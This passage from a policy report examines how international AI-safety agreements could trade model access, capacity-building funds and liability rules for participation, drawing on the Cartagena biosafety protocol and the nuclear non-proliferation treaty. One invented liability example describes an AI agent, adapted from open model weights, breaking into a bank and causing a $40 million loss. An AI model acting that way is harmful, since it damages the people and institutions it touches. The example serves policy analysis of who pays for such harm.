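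Restrictions may also make cooperation harder. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that export controls and zero-sum rivalry make countries less willing to take part in AI safety governance. Most of its contributors worked for Chinese institutions, and the argument serves China's interests. The argument is plausible for countries the controls target, but the renewed US–China talks suggest that resentment over chips does not prevent all cooperation on safety.

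### Models that companies withhold or give away

Companies decide where to offer their models, within the limits of sanctions and other laws. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. OpenAI and Anthropic also excluded Venezuela, and Anthropic excluded Libya and Myanmar. Later that year, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned from unsupported countries, wherever they operate.

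The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the US government more control over foreign access to AI models by requiring licences for some exports of model weights. The November 2026 rule removed that requirement. Developers therefore have more freedom to choose their customers, and a foreign government may end up negotiating with a company.

Companies can also withhold technology in response to regulation. In 2024 Meta refused to release an image-and-text model in the European Union, citing uncertainty about EU rules. Companies have less reason to return to a small market, so the possibility of delayed access may discourage a small country from demanding tests even if no government has threatened it.

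The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have given such countries another option by publishing the weights of capable models for anyone to download. These models trail the best American ones by some months, but many uses in schools, farming or public administration do not require the most capable model. A government can also keep using a downloaded model after a diplomatic quarrel.

A country that downloads a Chinese model still depends on chips, most of which are American-designed, and on companies continuing to publish new versions. The model may also avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Even so, a second supplier improves the country's bargaining position, much as non-GM food did for Zambia, because a state with a tolerable alternative can refuse poor terms.

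### Access as a side payment

In the earlier worked example, a developing state lost 2 under a safety rule, and a wealthy importer paid it to join. Access to AI could replace that payment. Several treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would let only an international laboratory develop models above a certain computing threshold. A state that gave up the chance to build such models would have a strong claim to use what the laboratory builds.

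*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy AI systems with pooled funds and distribute them to countries that the market serves poorly. The proposal is speculative, partly because a producer state would have to let an international body distribute technology it considers strategically important.

Dennis and colleagues divide the options for sharing AI's benefits into resources, access to models, and money. Services built for a particular task differ enough from general models to consider separately. The table below draws on their analysis, except for the last column, which is inferred from how each benefit is delivered.

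| What the state receives | Main attraction | Main weakness | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Local developers choose what to build | Of little use without skills, data and electricity | Easily if rented online, but not once the chips are in the country |
| Model access | Useful at once, with no training costs | Misuse, or dependence on a foreign supplier | Easily for an online service, but not for downloaded weights |
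| Revenue | The recipient can spend it on anything | Companies and taxpayers have to give up money | It can stop future payments |
| Services, such as a tool for diagnosing crop disease | A narrow tool is less dangerous | It may not be what the country needs most | Easily if it runs abroad |

Computing power is the most flexible of the technical options. States could pool it, as European governments pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and allocate time to researchers in poorer countries. Rented computing would be easier to adjust than a shipment of chips, and the provider could check for signs that someone was training a dangerous model, but countries that want independence would probably prefer owning the chips.

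Once a developer has trained a model, providing access to it costs relatively little, because each additional user requires only the computing power to answer their requests. Access can therefore be worth more to the recipient than it costs the developer, which is what makes a side payment worthwhile. Developers could charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

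A share of AI **revenue** suits a country whose main problem isn't a lack of AI. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. Such promises can weaken as the profits become more likely. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns so that money above the cap would go to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid instead, but in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

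AI services are the easiest form of access to start with. A tool that reads chest X-rays or advises farmers in their own language would help a country without giving it a general-purpose model. Dennis and colleagues recommend beginning with such applications and with basic digital infrastructure. These are sensible development policies, but they are weak incentives to join an agreement if donors would fund them anyway. A benefit encourages a state to join only if the state would go without it by staying out.

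Training officials and building testing laboratories would also help states use any of these, but such help supports regulation as much as it provides access to the technology.

### The nuclear bargain

The best-known agreement to trade access for restraint concerns nuclear technology. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, formalised a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to help one another develop it, and Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

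The treaty has about 190 parties, so Dennis and colleagues have some reason to call such bargains successful. It is less certain how much the promise of technology contributed. Many governments joined because they did not want their neighbours to build nuclear weapons, an ally protected them, or a superpower pressured them. Most countries have never built a nuclear power station, which suggests that access to reactors was not enough on its own to persuade them.

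The exchange also spread some danger. India never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2017, partly because countries with nuclear power programmes attract attention and risk sanctions if they try to build a bomb. The evidence shows why suppliers need continuing inspections, even though it does not show that assistance usually leads to weapons.

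Suppliers responded to India's test by coordinating their export controls. In 2008 they made an exception that let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty. They had strategic reasons for this, and India accepted inspections at its civilian plants. But the exception made membership look less valuable, because a state that had stayed out got much of what members had gained by giving up the bomb.

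Suppliers in an AI agreement could repeat this mistake by promising models to members and then selling them to a strategically useful outsider. Peaceful and harmful uses would also be harder to tell apart than they are with nuclear fuel. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, whereas weapons typically need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. A frontier model that finds flaws in software may help a defender and an attacker equally well, and no comparable measurement separates the two uses.

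The treaty has also caused lasting resentment. Five recognised nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals while the other members accepted restrictions, and critics complain that the five have done too little to disarm. An agreement that let the United States and China keep building frontier AI while others promised not to would invite the same complaint. Offering the other countries access to the technology might reduce it, but probably would not satisfy governments that want a say in what the leading states build.

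### Danger, dependence and open models

The benefits of access have to exceed the cost of the agreement for the state that receives it. Leave aside the safety the agreement provides, and let *a* be the value of the access on offer and *o* the value of whatever AI the state can get without signing. The producer keeps its promise with probability *q*. If it does not, the state goes back to the alternative and also loses *d*, because it has to rebuild services that depended on the withdrawn model. If the agreement's duties cost *c*, the state gains by joining when

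*q*(*a* − *o*) − (1 − *q*)*d* > *c*.

The invented example below uses *a* = 10, *d* = 5 and *c* = 4.

| Situation | Alternative (*o*) | Reliability (*q*) | Expected value of the offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alternative, reliable producer | 2 | 90% | 6.7 | Join |
| Poor alternative, unreliable producer | 2 | 60% | 2.8 | Refuse |
| Good open model, reliable producer | 6 | 90% | 3.1 | Refuse |

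The second row concerns withdrawal. Dennis and colleagues warn that a producer could wait until a country relies on its AI and then threaten to cut off access over an unrelated policy. The worry is realistic for digital services, since in July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under sanctions imposed by the EU but not by India's government. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also stress that rivalry between the United States and China influences who receives AI's benefits, so a promise made during friendly relations may not last.

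A treaty could make the promise of access more reliable by limiting the grounds for withdrawal, requiring several months' notice and guaranteeing service from a second supplier. But the threat of withdrawal also gives members a reason to follow the safety rules. The treaty would need to let a producer suspend access for a serious breach of those rules, but not over a trade dispute. An independent body would have to decide which had happened.

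Downloaded weights and locally owned chips protect a country from coercion because nobody can withdraw them, but they leave the producer with little control if someone misuses them. Dennis and colleagues suggest keeping the most capable models behind an online service and checking how people use shared computing power. Those checks would reduce the danger, but they would also let a foreign company see part of what a ministry or laboratory was doing. Some governments would consider that unacceptable, particularly for health records or defence.

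More access can also strengthen competitors. In Stafford and Trager's model of technology races, a transfer that brings a laggard closer to the leader may encourage the laggard to race. Giving thousands of advanced chips to a near-rival might do this, while giving a medical service to a small state would not, so countries should not all receive the same package.

Open models weaken the bargain in the third row by making the alternative nearly as good as the offer. In the example with the reliable producer, the state would refuse once *o* exceeded 5. Producers could respond by restricting open models or the chips that run them, then offering relief to states that sign. That would increase their leverage, but as Dennis and colleagues point out, it would in effect take away technology that countries might otherwise have obtained through the market. A government that joined on those terms would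 have a reason to leave as soon as it found another supplier.

A better offer would be something that open models cannot yet provide. Before releasing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a developer could let hospitals, banks and public agencies in member states use it under supervision to repair their systems. An open model that arrives six months later would be a poor substitute, because attackers might have had the same capability for most of that time. The producer would benefit too, because attackers would have fewer vulnerable computers abroad from which to attack its own. The offer would need renewing with each new generation of models, which would give both sides a reason to stay in the agreement.

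## Capacity-building in exchange for participation

Early access to an AI model is of little use to a ministry that has nobody to test it. Developing countries had the same problem with GM seed, so in the Cartagena talks they asked for money and training as well as the right to refuse imports. They got a promise of help, but no procedure to follow if it did not arrive.

### What a right to refuse is worth

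As an invented example, suppose companies offer a state 100 products. Ninety are safe and worth 10 each, and the other ten are harmful. The state cannot tell them apart, but a trained regulator would catch eight of the harmful products and wrongly reject nine of the safe ones. The table shows the total value to the state, before the regulator's costs.

| Loss from each harmful product | No right to refuse | Right to refuse, no testing | Right to refuse, working regulator |
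|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 300 | 690 |
| 120 | −300 | 0 | 570 |

The right adds nothing in the first row, because a state that cannot test products does best by accepting all of them. It is worth 300 in the second row, but only if the state bans every product, including 90 safe ones. A working regulator adds 390 in the first row and 570 in the second.

Borrowing another government's assessment is much cheaper, but somebody still has to judge whether it fits local conditions.

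### What the Protocol promised

Article 22 of the Protocol requires parties to cooperate in developing the people and institutions needed for biosafety. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Framework and Action Plan for Capacity-Building*, they must take full account of developing countries' need for money, technology and know-how. Article 28 makes the Convention's funding body, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), responsible for funding the Protocol too. Rich countries may also give money directly. Neither article specifies how much funding should be provided.

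Article 28 also requires parties to take into account Article 20 of the Convention, which comes close to a conditional bargain. Under Article 20, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries keep their promises on money and technology. But nobody is responsible for deciding when donors have fallen short, or which duties a developing country may then put off.

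One of the two practical tools the parties added is a roster of specialists, nominated by governments, whom a state can ask for help with a difficult application. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (2010) includes a separate decision on the roster. A visiting expert can help with one application but does not set up a permanent office.

The other tool is a series of action plans. When the parties adopted one in 2006, they decided to review it every five years based on an independent evaluation, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The current plan, from 2022, sets out activities and indicators for 14 goals, as the Convention's *Decisions of the Tenth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2023) explains.

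### The UNEP projects

Most of the early practical help came through the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), with GEF money. In the late 1990s a pilot costing about $2.7 million helped 18 countries. In 2001 UNEP began a project to help 100 countries write national biosafety frameworks, meaning a draft law, a procedure for handling applications, and plans for monitoring and public consultation. The budget, including the participating governments' own contributions, was $38.4 million, an average of $384,000 per country. The project eventually covered more than 120 countries. Separate projects helped 12 countries put their frameworks into practice.

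The GEF's evaluation office reviewed this work in 2006. It found that the support had encouraged countries to ratify the Protocol, but that training in risk assessment was often too basic and the standard project design did not account enough for differences between countries. Two years later, a United Nations University study concluded that as many as 100 developing countries still could not manage and monitor modern biotechnology effectively.

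These findings do not prove that the projects were badly run. Many of the countries had no GM crops and received no applications, so their governments had little reason to keep a laboratory open. The money was also for writing frameworks, whereas a regulator needs funding every year.

Since 2006 the GEF has given each country an allocation for biodiversity and let it choose the projects. This respects national priorities, but a biosafety laboratory then competes with national parks for the same money.

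### Staff, laws and laboratories today

The projects' most lasting result is probably staff. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, almost all parties had permanent employees working on biosafety in 2022, although in a small ministry that can mean one official with several other jobs.

Getting countries to pass laws has been harder. In June 2026 the compliance committee of the Convention on Biological Diversity's biosafety protocol was monitoring 18 parties that had submitted plans to put missing measures in place. It saw only limited progress, despite its own efforts and some financial support. Kyrgyzstan reported that it had adopted a law, and UNEP was helping Burundi, Guinea and Morocco with theirs. Barbados, which hosted the AI safety summit five months later, appeared to have made no progress.

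A lack of money cannot explain every delay. Six other parties had repeatedly failed to answer the committee's requests for a plan, and two of them, Kuwait and the Bahamas, are high-income countries. The committee also recognised that the technical staff who help draft a biosafety law cannot make a parliament pass it.

Laboratories are the weakest part of biosafety capacity. *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body on Scientific* (Nyingi and Kantai, 2026) reports Peru's statement that 80% of parties still lack the capacity to identify LMOs. A laboratory needs equipment, validated methods and reference samples of each GM variety, so it starts to go out of date when companies release new varieties. Vanuatu, speaking for Pacific island states, said that almost three-quarters of parties had insufficient or no national resources for biosafety.

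Governments that want aid have a reason to stress their weaknesses, so these percentages may be somewhat high. But 38 of the 173 parties had not submitted their latest national report by June, and those parties are unlikely to be the best equipped.

### The October 2026 meeting

Delegates met in Nairobi in August to prepare the decisions for the Protocol's October meeting in Yerevan. Their draft noted "with concern that important gaps persist", particularly in risk assessment, risk management and the detection of LMOs. It called on developed countries to provide adequate and predictable funds.

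Parties disagreed about how the money should reach recipients. A proposed paragraph asked for direct, dedicated funding channels for biosafety, which Malawi called critical to carrying out the Protocol. Nyingi and Kantai report that Japan wanted the reference to direct funding in brackets, and the EU wanted the whole paragraph in brackets. Donors have a case for keeping some control, since a special fund for each treaty adds administration. But more than twenty years after the Protocol took effect, the existing system had still left most parties short of money.

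The parties adopted eight decisions under the Protocol in Yerevan on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists the risk assessment of LMOs among the subjects of the wider conference's decisions. The conference also made more financial, scientific and technical support for developing countries a priority until 2030, but this priority does not oblige any particular government to pay.

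Some new money may be available from the GEF, whose latest funding round has attracted pledges of about $3.9 billion. Of this, 35%, or roughly $1.4 billion, is reserved for all biodiversity work, from coral reefs to biosafety. A separate part of the round can pay for regional and global biosafety projects, so countries need not always use their national allocations. But according to a draft text in Nairobi, only half of the developed country parties had contributed to the round.

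Poorer states also have few negotiators in the talks over this money. At preparatory talks in Rome in February, organisers funded only one delegate from each developing country, and many delegations could not keep up with all the meetings, according to Third World Network.

### Whose rules donors taught

Training regulators also teaches them a particular approach to regulation. In 2003, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched the Program for Biosafety Systems, managed by the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington. The programme advised governments in Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria and elsewhere on biosafety laws and field trials. In 2005, the campaign group GRAIN accused USAID of using such aid to open markets for American seed companies.

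European donors more often supported cautious regulation. Norway paid for courses at GenØk, a biosafety centre in Tromsø, and after the food-aid dispute it helped Zambia set up a laboratory to detect GM material. Germany funded biosafety work at the African Union. Paarlberg also directed his complaint about exported European rules at the UNEP projects, which he thought steered governments towards highly precautionary laws.

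The African Union's model law complicates his account. African experts began drafting it in 1999, with the Ethiopian negotiator Tewolde Egziabher in a leading role, and the Union endorsed it in 2003. It went further than the Protocol by requiring consent for GM products as well as living organisms and by making whoever introduced them strictly liable for damage. Tewolde had demanded much the same on behalf of the Like-Minded Group before the UNEP project began, so these requirements were not simply European ideas.

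Donors also seem to have influenced the wording of laws more than later decisions. Kenya passed its 2009 law with help from the American programme, and its cabinet banned GM food three years later. Ethiopia adopted a very strict law in 2009, relaxed it in 2015 and then approved Bt cotton. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly as donors tend to choose governments that already agree with them, but they suggest that funding a law does not ensure control over how a later government uses it.

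Zambia's laboratory may have been the more useful kind of gift, because a test for GM maize gives the same result whether a government wants to ban the maize or label it.

### What the AI offers contain

Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors. The summit's final call urged these groups to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not give an amount.

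A pool of processors could help a regulator test models whose weights are public, but to test a closed model the regulator would also need access from the developer. A pool in Brazil, Malaysia or Indonesia could need an American licence for its chips.

Guterres called for a global fund on AI in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing. China promised in 2024 to hold ten courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and Xi offered further training places when the Shanghai organisation was founded. The US State Department and eight technology companies announced more than $100 million for AI in developing countries in September 2024. Their plans included computing credits, which are worth less to a country than cash because it can spend them only with the company that issued them. The Trump administration closed USAID the following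 year, which shows the risk of relying on a single donor to pay a regulator's staff.

| Offer | Promised | Delivered | Use or testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgetown call | Regional processor pools and more investment | A proposal, with no sum reported | Mainly use, though the pools could run tests |
| UN global fund | Target of $3 billion | A target does not show what donors have paid | Mainly use |
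| Chinese training | Ten courses by the end of 2025, then more places | Courses since September 2024 | Mainly use |
| US partnership of 2024 | More than $100 million, with companies | Cash is hard to separate from credits | Mainly use |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint work on test methods | Joint tests in ten languages | Testing |

The item in the last row involves much less money than the others but is closest to what a regulator needs. Kenya belongs to the network, a group of government testing bodies, and took part in a 2025 exercise that checked models' safeguards in languages including Swahili.

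The UN's scientific panel discussed the difference between using and testing AI in a November 2026 brief, which the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) summarises. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, besides computing power, models and trained people, countries need the capacity to evaluate and govern AI systems. Because safeguards are weaker in some languages, the panel sees value in test questions that developers write with native speakers. These questions cost far less than a data centre, and a country with no frontier developer could produce them.

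Low-income countries are also short of teams to respond to emergencies. The figures Gill cited, 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to Global Issues. The Bank classes more than 80 countries as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so the average is around six teams per rich country and one for every four poor ones. The count does not measure the teams' size or skill. A team that can restore a hospital's network may not know how to test an AI model, so a country needs money for both jobs.

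### A bargain that donors cannot quietly drop

In a conditional bargain, each side must have something the other wants. Developing states could offer prompt incident reports, acceptance of shared test results and controls on data centres that might otherwise host untested models. In return, they would receive trained staff, access to models and reliable funding. This capacity would be a side payment, in the sense used in the earlier worked example.

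Suppose 30 developing states join and each opens a testing office. Six employees at $50,000 a year, plus $200,000 for training and equipment, would cost $500,000 per country, or $15 million in all. Three regional centres with specialist staff and processors would cost another $10 million each per year, bringing the total to $45 million a year, or $225 million over five years. That is 7.5% of Guterres's $3 billion target. The salary and equipment costs are guesses, but even if the whole plan cost twice as much, it would take only 15% of the target.

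| Stage | Donors and developers | Recipient state | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before duties begin | Donors put two years' money, $90 million, in a trust account | Names a responsible office | The trustee publishes the balance |
| Year 1 | The fund pays for staff and training; developers open models to the regional centres | Hires staff and submits a draft law to parliament | An auditor checks the payroll; the centres confirm their access |
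| Year 2 | The fund supplies test methods and computing time | Takes a blind test, then starts its reporting duties | Independent examiners score the test |
| Years 3 to 5 | The fund's share of salaries falls from 100% to 50% | Pays the rest from its budget and from fees on developers | The auditor publishes accounts; examiners repeat the test |

The trust account protects recipients, who would otherwise have to hire people with only a pledge of funding. It also protects donors, because the trustee releases the money only as each stage is completed. If a state took its first-year money and left, the fund would lose about $500,000 instead of the $2.5 million set aside for that state over five years.

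Payment should depend on steps that officials control, such as hiring staff and submitting a draft law. Officials cannot guarantee that parliament will pass the law, as the Protocol's compliance committee has already seen. If parliament rejected it, the office could still test models and advise ministers.

Passing a blind test matters more than having staff on the payroll. Examiners could give each office ten models, four with planted flaws, and require it to find at least three while raising no more than one false alarm. European laboratories that detect GM food already take comparative tests of this kind. The Cartagena Protocol mostly relies on governments' own answers. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists indicators such as qualified staff, adequate budgets and access to detection equipment, and takes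 all three from national reports. Self-reported answers are useful for finding out what countries need, but they are a poor basis for releasing money.

Donors would save money by failing recipients, so they should not choose the examiners alone. The executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. An AI fund could use the same split and bar examiners who work for an AI developer. Recipients should also choose their own trainers. Otherwise an American or Chinese donor could again combine technical help with its preferred rules, or with a course on its companies' products.

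Fixed shares would make it harder for each donor to wait for the others. The Protocol already finances its small secretariat this way, using the UN's scale of contributions. For 2022 China owed the most, $404,359, while the poorest countries owed no more than $236 each, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Some parties were behind on their payments, but everyone could see what each owed. However, the budget was under $3 million, and governments would probably resist fixed shares of a larger sum more strongly.

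The Montreal Protocol also lets a developing country notify the secretariat if it cannot meet its obligations because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The parties must then decide what to do, and they cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime.

An AI agreement could likewise let recipients suspend some duties when donors fall behind on payments, but it should not suspend every duty. If 30 recipient states stopped reporting dangerous incidents, everyone would be less safe, including those states, so emergency warnings should continue. A recipient could instead pause the duties that mainly save donors and their companies money, such as accepting shared test results without repeating the tests. A donor more than six months late would lose its vote on the fund's spending, and its developers would have to apply separately in each of the 30 markets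 until it paid. The trust account would keep the offices open for up to two years during a dispute.

These penalties would make a missed payment public and give the donor's companies a reason to complain about it at home. They would not deter a government that had decided to leave, and many of the 30 markets would be small.

Some recipients will never need a full testing office. A country of 100,000 people could assign most of its $500,000 a year to the regional centre and keep one or two officials who can interpret the centre's results and have the legal authority to order a service closed.

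## Liability for harm that crosses borders

A testing office can close a dangerous service, but someone still has to pay for the damage the service has already caused. Developing states pressed this point about GM crops throughout the Cartagena talks and got a separate treaty on liability ten years later, but no comparable treaty exists for AI.

### From Article 27 to Nagoya

Developing countries expected to buy seed and grain from companies whose laboratories and assets were abroad. If a modified gene spread through local maize, the importing country would bear the damage while the company kept its profits. Many of these governments therefore argued that living modified organisms (LMOs) should cross borders only after states had agreed who would pay for any harm.

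Exporters had reasons to resist liability rules, even though they were confident that their crops were safe and should have expected to pay little. Special rules for LMOs would imply that GM crops were more dangerous than ordinary ones, and a foreign court might blame a company on weak evidence. Bulk grain also passes through farmers, warehouses and shippers, and a broad rule could make any of them pay for harm caused by seed they did not design. Industrial countries added, with some justification, that the subject was too complex to settle in the time available, though delay also served their interests.

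Article 27 of the Protocol left the question to later negotiations, which ran from 2004 to October 2010. Ethiopia, India, South Africa and several other developing countries wanted binding rules on civil liability, under which a victim sues for compensation. Japan, Brazil and Paraguay wanted a non-binding text. The compromise relies mainly on government agencies, instead of courts, to order companies to repair the damage. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *About the Nagoya* calls this an "administrative approach".

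### What the Supplementary Protocol requires

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol (United Nations, 2010) defines damage as an adverse effect on efforts to conserve biodiversity and use it sustainably, and it also takes risks to people's health into account. The effect must be observable and significant. One test of significance is whether nature would recover by itself within a reasonable time.

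The treaty covers grain as well as seed, and illegal and accidental shipments as well as authorised ones. A party must also apply its law to LMOs from countries outside the treaty, so an American exporter is not exempt.

An operator is anyone in direct or indirect control of the LMO. Domestic law decides who that is, and it could be the developer, the importer or the carrier. If damage occurs, the operator must immediately inform the authorities, evaluate the damage and take response measures. If a GM grass invaded a wetland, for example, officials could order the importer to remove it and replant native species. If the importer did nothing, officials could do the work themselves and recover the cost. Officials must also order preventive action if damage is sufficiently likely.

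The treaty leaves much of the rest to domestic law, including proof of causation, time limits, insurance and any cap on costs. Each country may also add any exemptions it sees fit. Parties must have civil liability rules for injuries and property losses associated with damage to biodiversity, but their existing general law can be enough. A farmer who loses export sales because GM grain got into the harvest has no claim under the treaty's definition of damage unless biodiversity was also damaged.

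The Supplementary Protocol needed 40 ratifications and entered into force on 5 March 2018. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya* lists 55 parties, about a third as many as the Cartagena Protocol has. Of the 55, 24 are the EU and its member states, and 12 are African.

According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, no former member of the Miami Group has joined the Supplementary Protocol. Ethiopia and South Africa also stayed out, although they had wanted stronger rules, while Japan joined after arguing for weaker ones. Perhaps the compromise demanded little enough for Japan to accept but offered too little compensation to keep its natural supporters interested. Some ministries may also have had more urgent laws to pass. A stronger treaty looks unlikely, since Tsioumani and Rabitz find that the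 Convention's parties have made less law on biotechnology since 2010.

### The seed companies' own scheme

In 2008, while governments were still negotiating, six seed companies announced a scheme called the Compact. BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta each promised to repair or pay for any damage their own LMOs did to biodiversity. Mergers have since reduced the six to four. Only states can make claims, and they must prove that a member's product caused significant damage compared with earlier conditions. Arbitrators settle disputes, and their decision binds the company up to a financial limit.

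The companies wrote the Compact's standard of proof for claimants, which is an obvious weakness. But unlike the treaty, the Compact has companies agree to arbitration in advance, so they cannot later object that a foreign tribunal has no authority over them.

No government is publicly known to have ordered repairs under the Supplementary Protocol or filed a claim under the Compact. This fits the industry's view that GM crops do little environmental harm, but it could also be because the definition of damage is narrow and few countries have measured their biodiversity well enough to prove a change. Since 2004, for example, researchers have found GM canola growing wild near Japanese ports, probably from spilled imports, but Japanese authorities have not treated its presence alone as damage to biodiversity.

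The largest payments for GM accidents have come from ordinary lawsuits over lost sales. In 2006 traces of an unapproved Bayer rice turned up in American long-grain rice, and foreign buyers restricted imports. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American farmers up to $750 million. The farmers could sue at home, in courts with power over Bayer's American business, an advantage that a farmer in a poor importing country would rarely have.

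### One break-in and three countries

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of an AI model, and an Indian firm adapts the model into an agent that repairs payment systems. The agent breaks into a bank in Barbados, and the bank loses $40 million.

Under a definition like the Supplementary Protocol's, Barbados could probably name the Indian firm as the operator, because the firm chose the agent's goals and tools and could have stopped it. The American company is a harder case because it gave up control of the model when it published the weights, but it had the best opportunity to test the model beforehand. If it had sold access online instead, its responsibility would be clearer, because it could have detected the attack and cut the agent off.

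Joint liability would protect the bank best, because the bank could claim the full $40 million from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. But it would also make developers more reluctant to publish model weights, and many poorer countries depend on open models for cheap access to AI.

Causation is harder to prove for a software attack than for GM seed. Inserted DNA can identify a plant's origin years later, but a software attack may leave no comparable marker, and the companies hold most of the logs. Investigators could run the original and adapted versions of the model on a copy of the bank's system. If the original attempted a break-in in 2 of 200 trials and the adapted version in 60, the adaptation would explain most of the danger. The bank would need access to both versions to show this. A court could presume causation against a company that refused to hand over its logs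 or had deleted them.

A Barbadian court would probably hear the case because the loss occurred there, but the companies may own nothing in Barbados. If so, the bank would have to ask an American or Indian court to enforce the judgment. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not help, because neither the United States nor India is bound by it. Its rule for accidents also covers only physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the harmful act took place in the country whose court gave the judgment.

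The bank could sue in the United States instead, but American judges can send a case abroad if they think another court is better placed to hear it. They did this after the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India. Union Carbide, the American company that owned most of the plant, settled in India for $470 million, about a seventh of what the Indian government had claimed.

Arbitration looks more promising. A 1958 convention normally requires courts in about 170 countries, including all three in the example, to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Barbados could require AI suppliers to accept arbitration of claims by anyone their products harm there. This would not bind a developer that published its model's weights and sold nothing in Barbados. Such developers would have to join a scheme like the Compact voluntarily, or their home governments would have to compel them to join.

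### AI liability law in 2026

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier to prove claims for harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. The announcement came in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, but several governments and much of the industry already opposed the directive.

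The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not negligent, and a court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, which removes much of the difficulty Europeans would face in enforcing a judgment abroad. But only individuals can claim, so a bank could not recover its financial losses under the directive.

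The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability. In September 2026 Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing US laws could already hold AI companies and executives accountable for dangerous products, according to IBTimes UK's *AI CEOs Can Already Face Legal Liability for Dangerous or 'Unvetted' Systems* (2026). She may be right about harm to Americans, but a penalty paid to the US government would not compensate a bank in Barbados. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let victims sue developers under product liability rules and require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. Barbados could copy that requirement, but a developer could more easily afford to leave its market than the American one.

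allAfrica's account of the framework Guterres outlined at Bridgetown does not include Mottley's demand that developers pay for such damage. Xinhua reports that Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year. Leaving out liability would make that deadline easier to meet, as it did for the Cartagena negotiators.

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Liability could discourage this, because a company that reports a near miss may be giving evidence to future claimants. An agreement could forbid the use of these reports in court while still letting victims obtain the original logs.

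### Backing an estimate with money

Liability is unusually attractive to states that disagree about risk because they can agree on it without first settling that disagreement. A developer that thinks an accident is very unlikely should find it cheap to promise to pay for one. If it refuses, importers have some reason to doubt its confidence, although it may simply distrust the courts.

In the invented example below, a developer expects to earn $150 million from releasing a model, and releases it if that is more than it expects to pay for damage.

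| Situation | Developer's estimate of the risk | Expected harm | Expected payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $10 billion, paid in full | 0.1% | $10 million | $10 million | Release |
| Harm of $10 billion, paid in full | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | Hold back |
| Harm of $10 billion, but victims have only a 10% chance of collecting | 2% | $200 million | $20 million | Release |
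| Harm of $5 trillion, but the developer has only $100 billion | 0.1% | $5 billion | $100 million | Release |

Liability works well in the first two rows. An importer that puts the risk at 2% can trade on the basis of the developer's 0.1% estimate, because the developer will pay if that estimate is wrong. In the third row, weak enforcement makes a dangerous release profitable.

The last row shows the most serious objection. The developer releases the model even though it estimates the expected harm at 33 times its expected earnings, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Money is also a poor remedy for mass deaths, and after a severe loss of control there might be no working court to award it.

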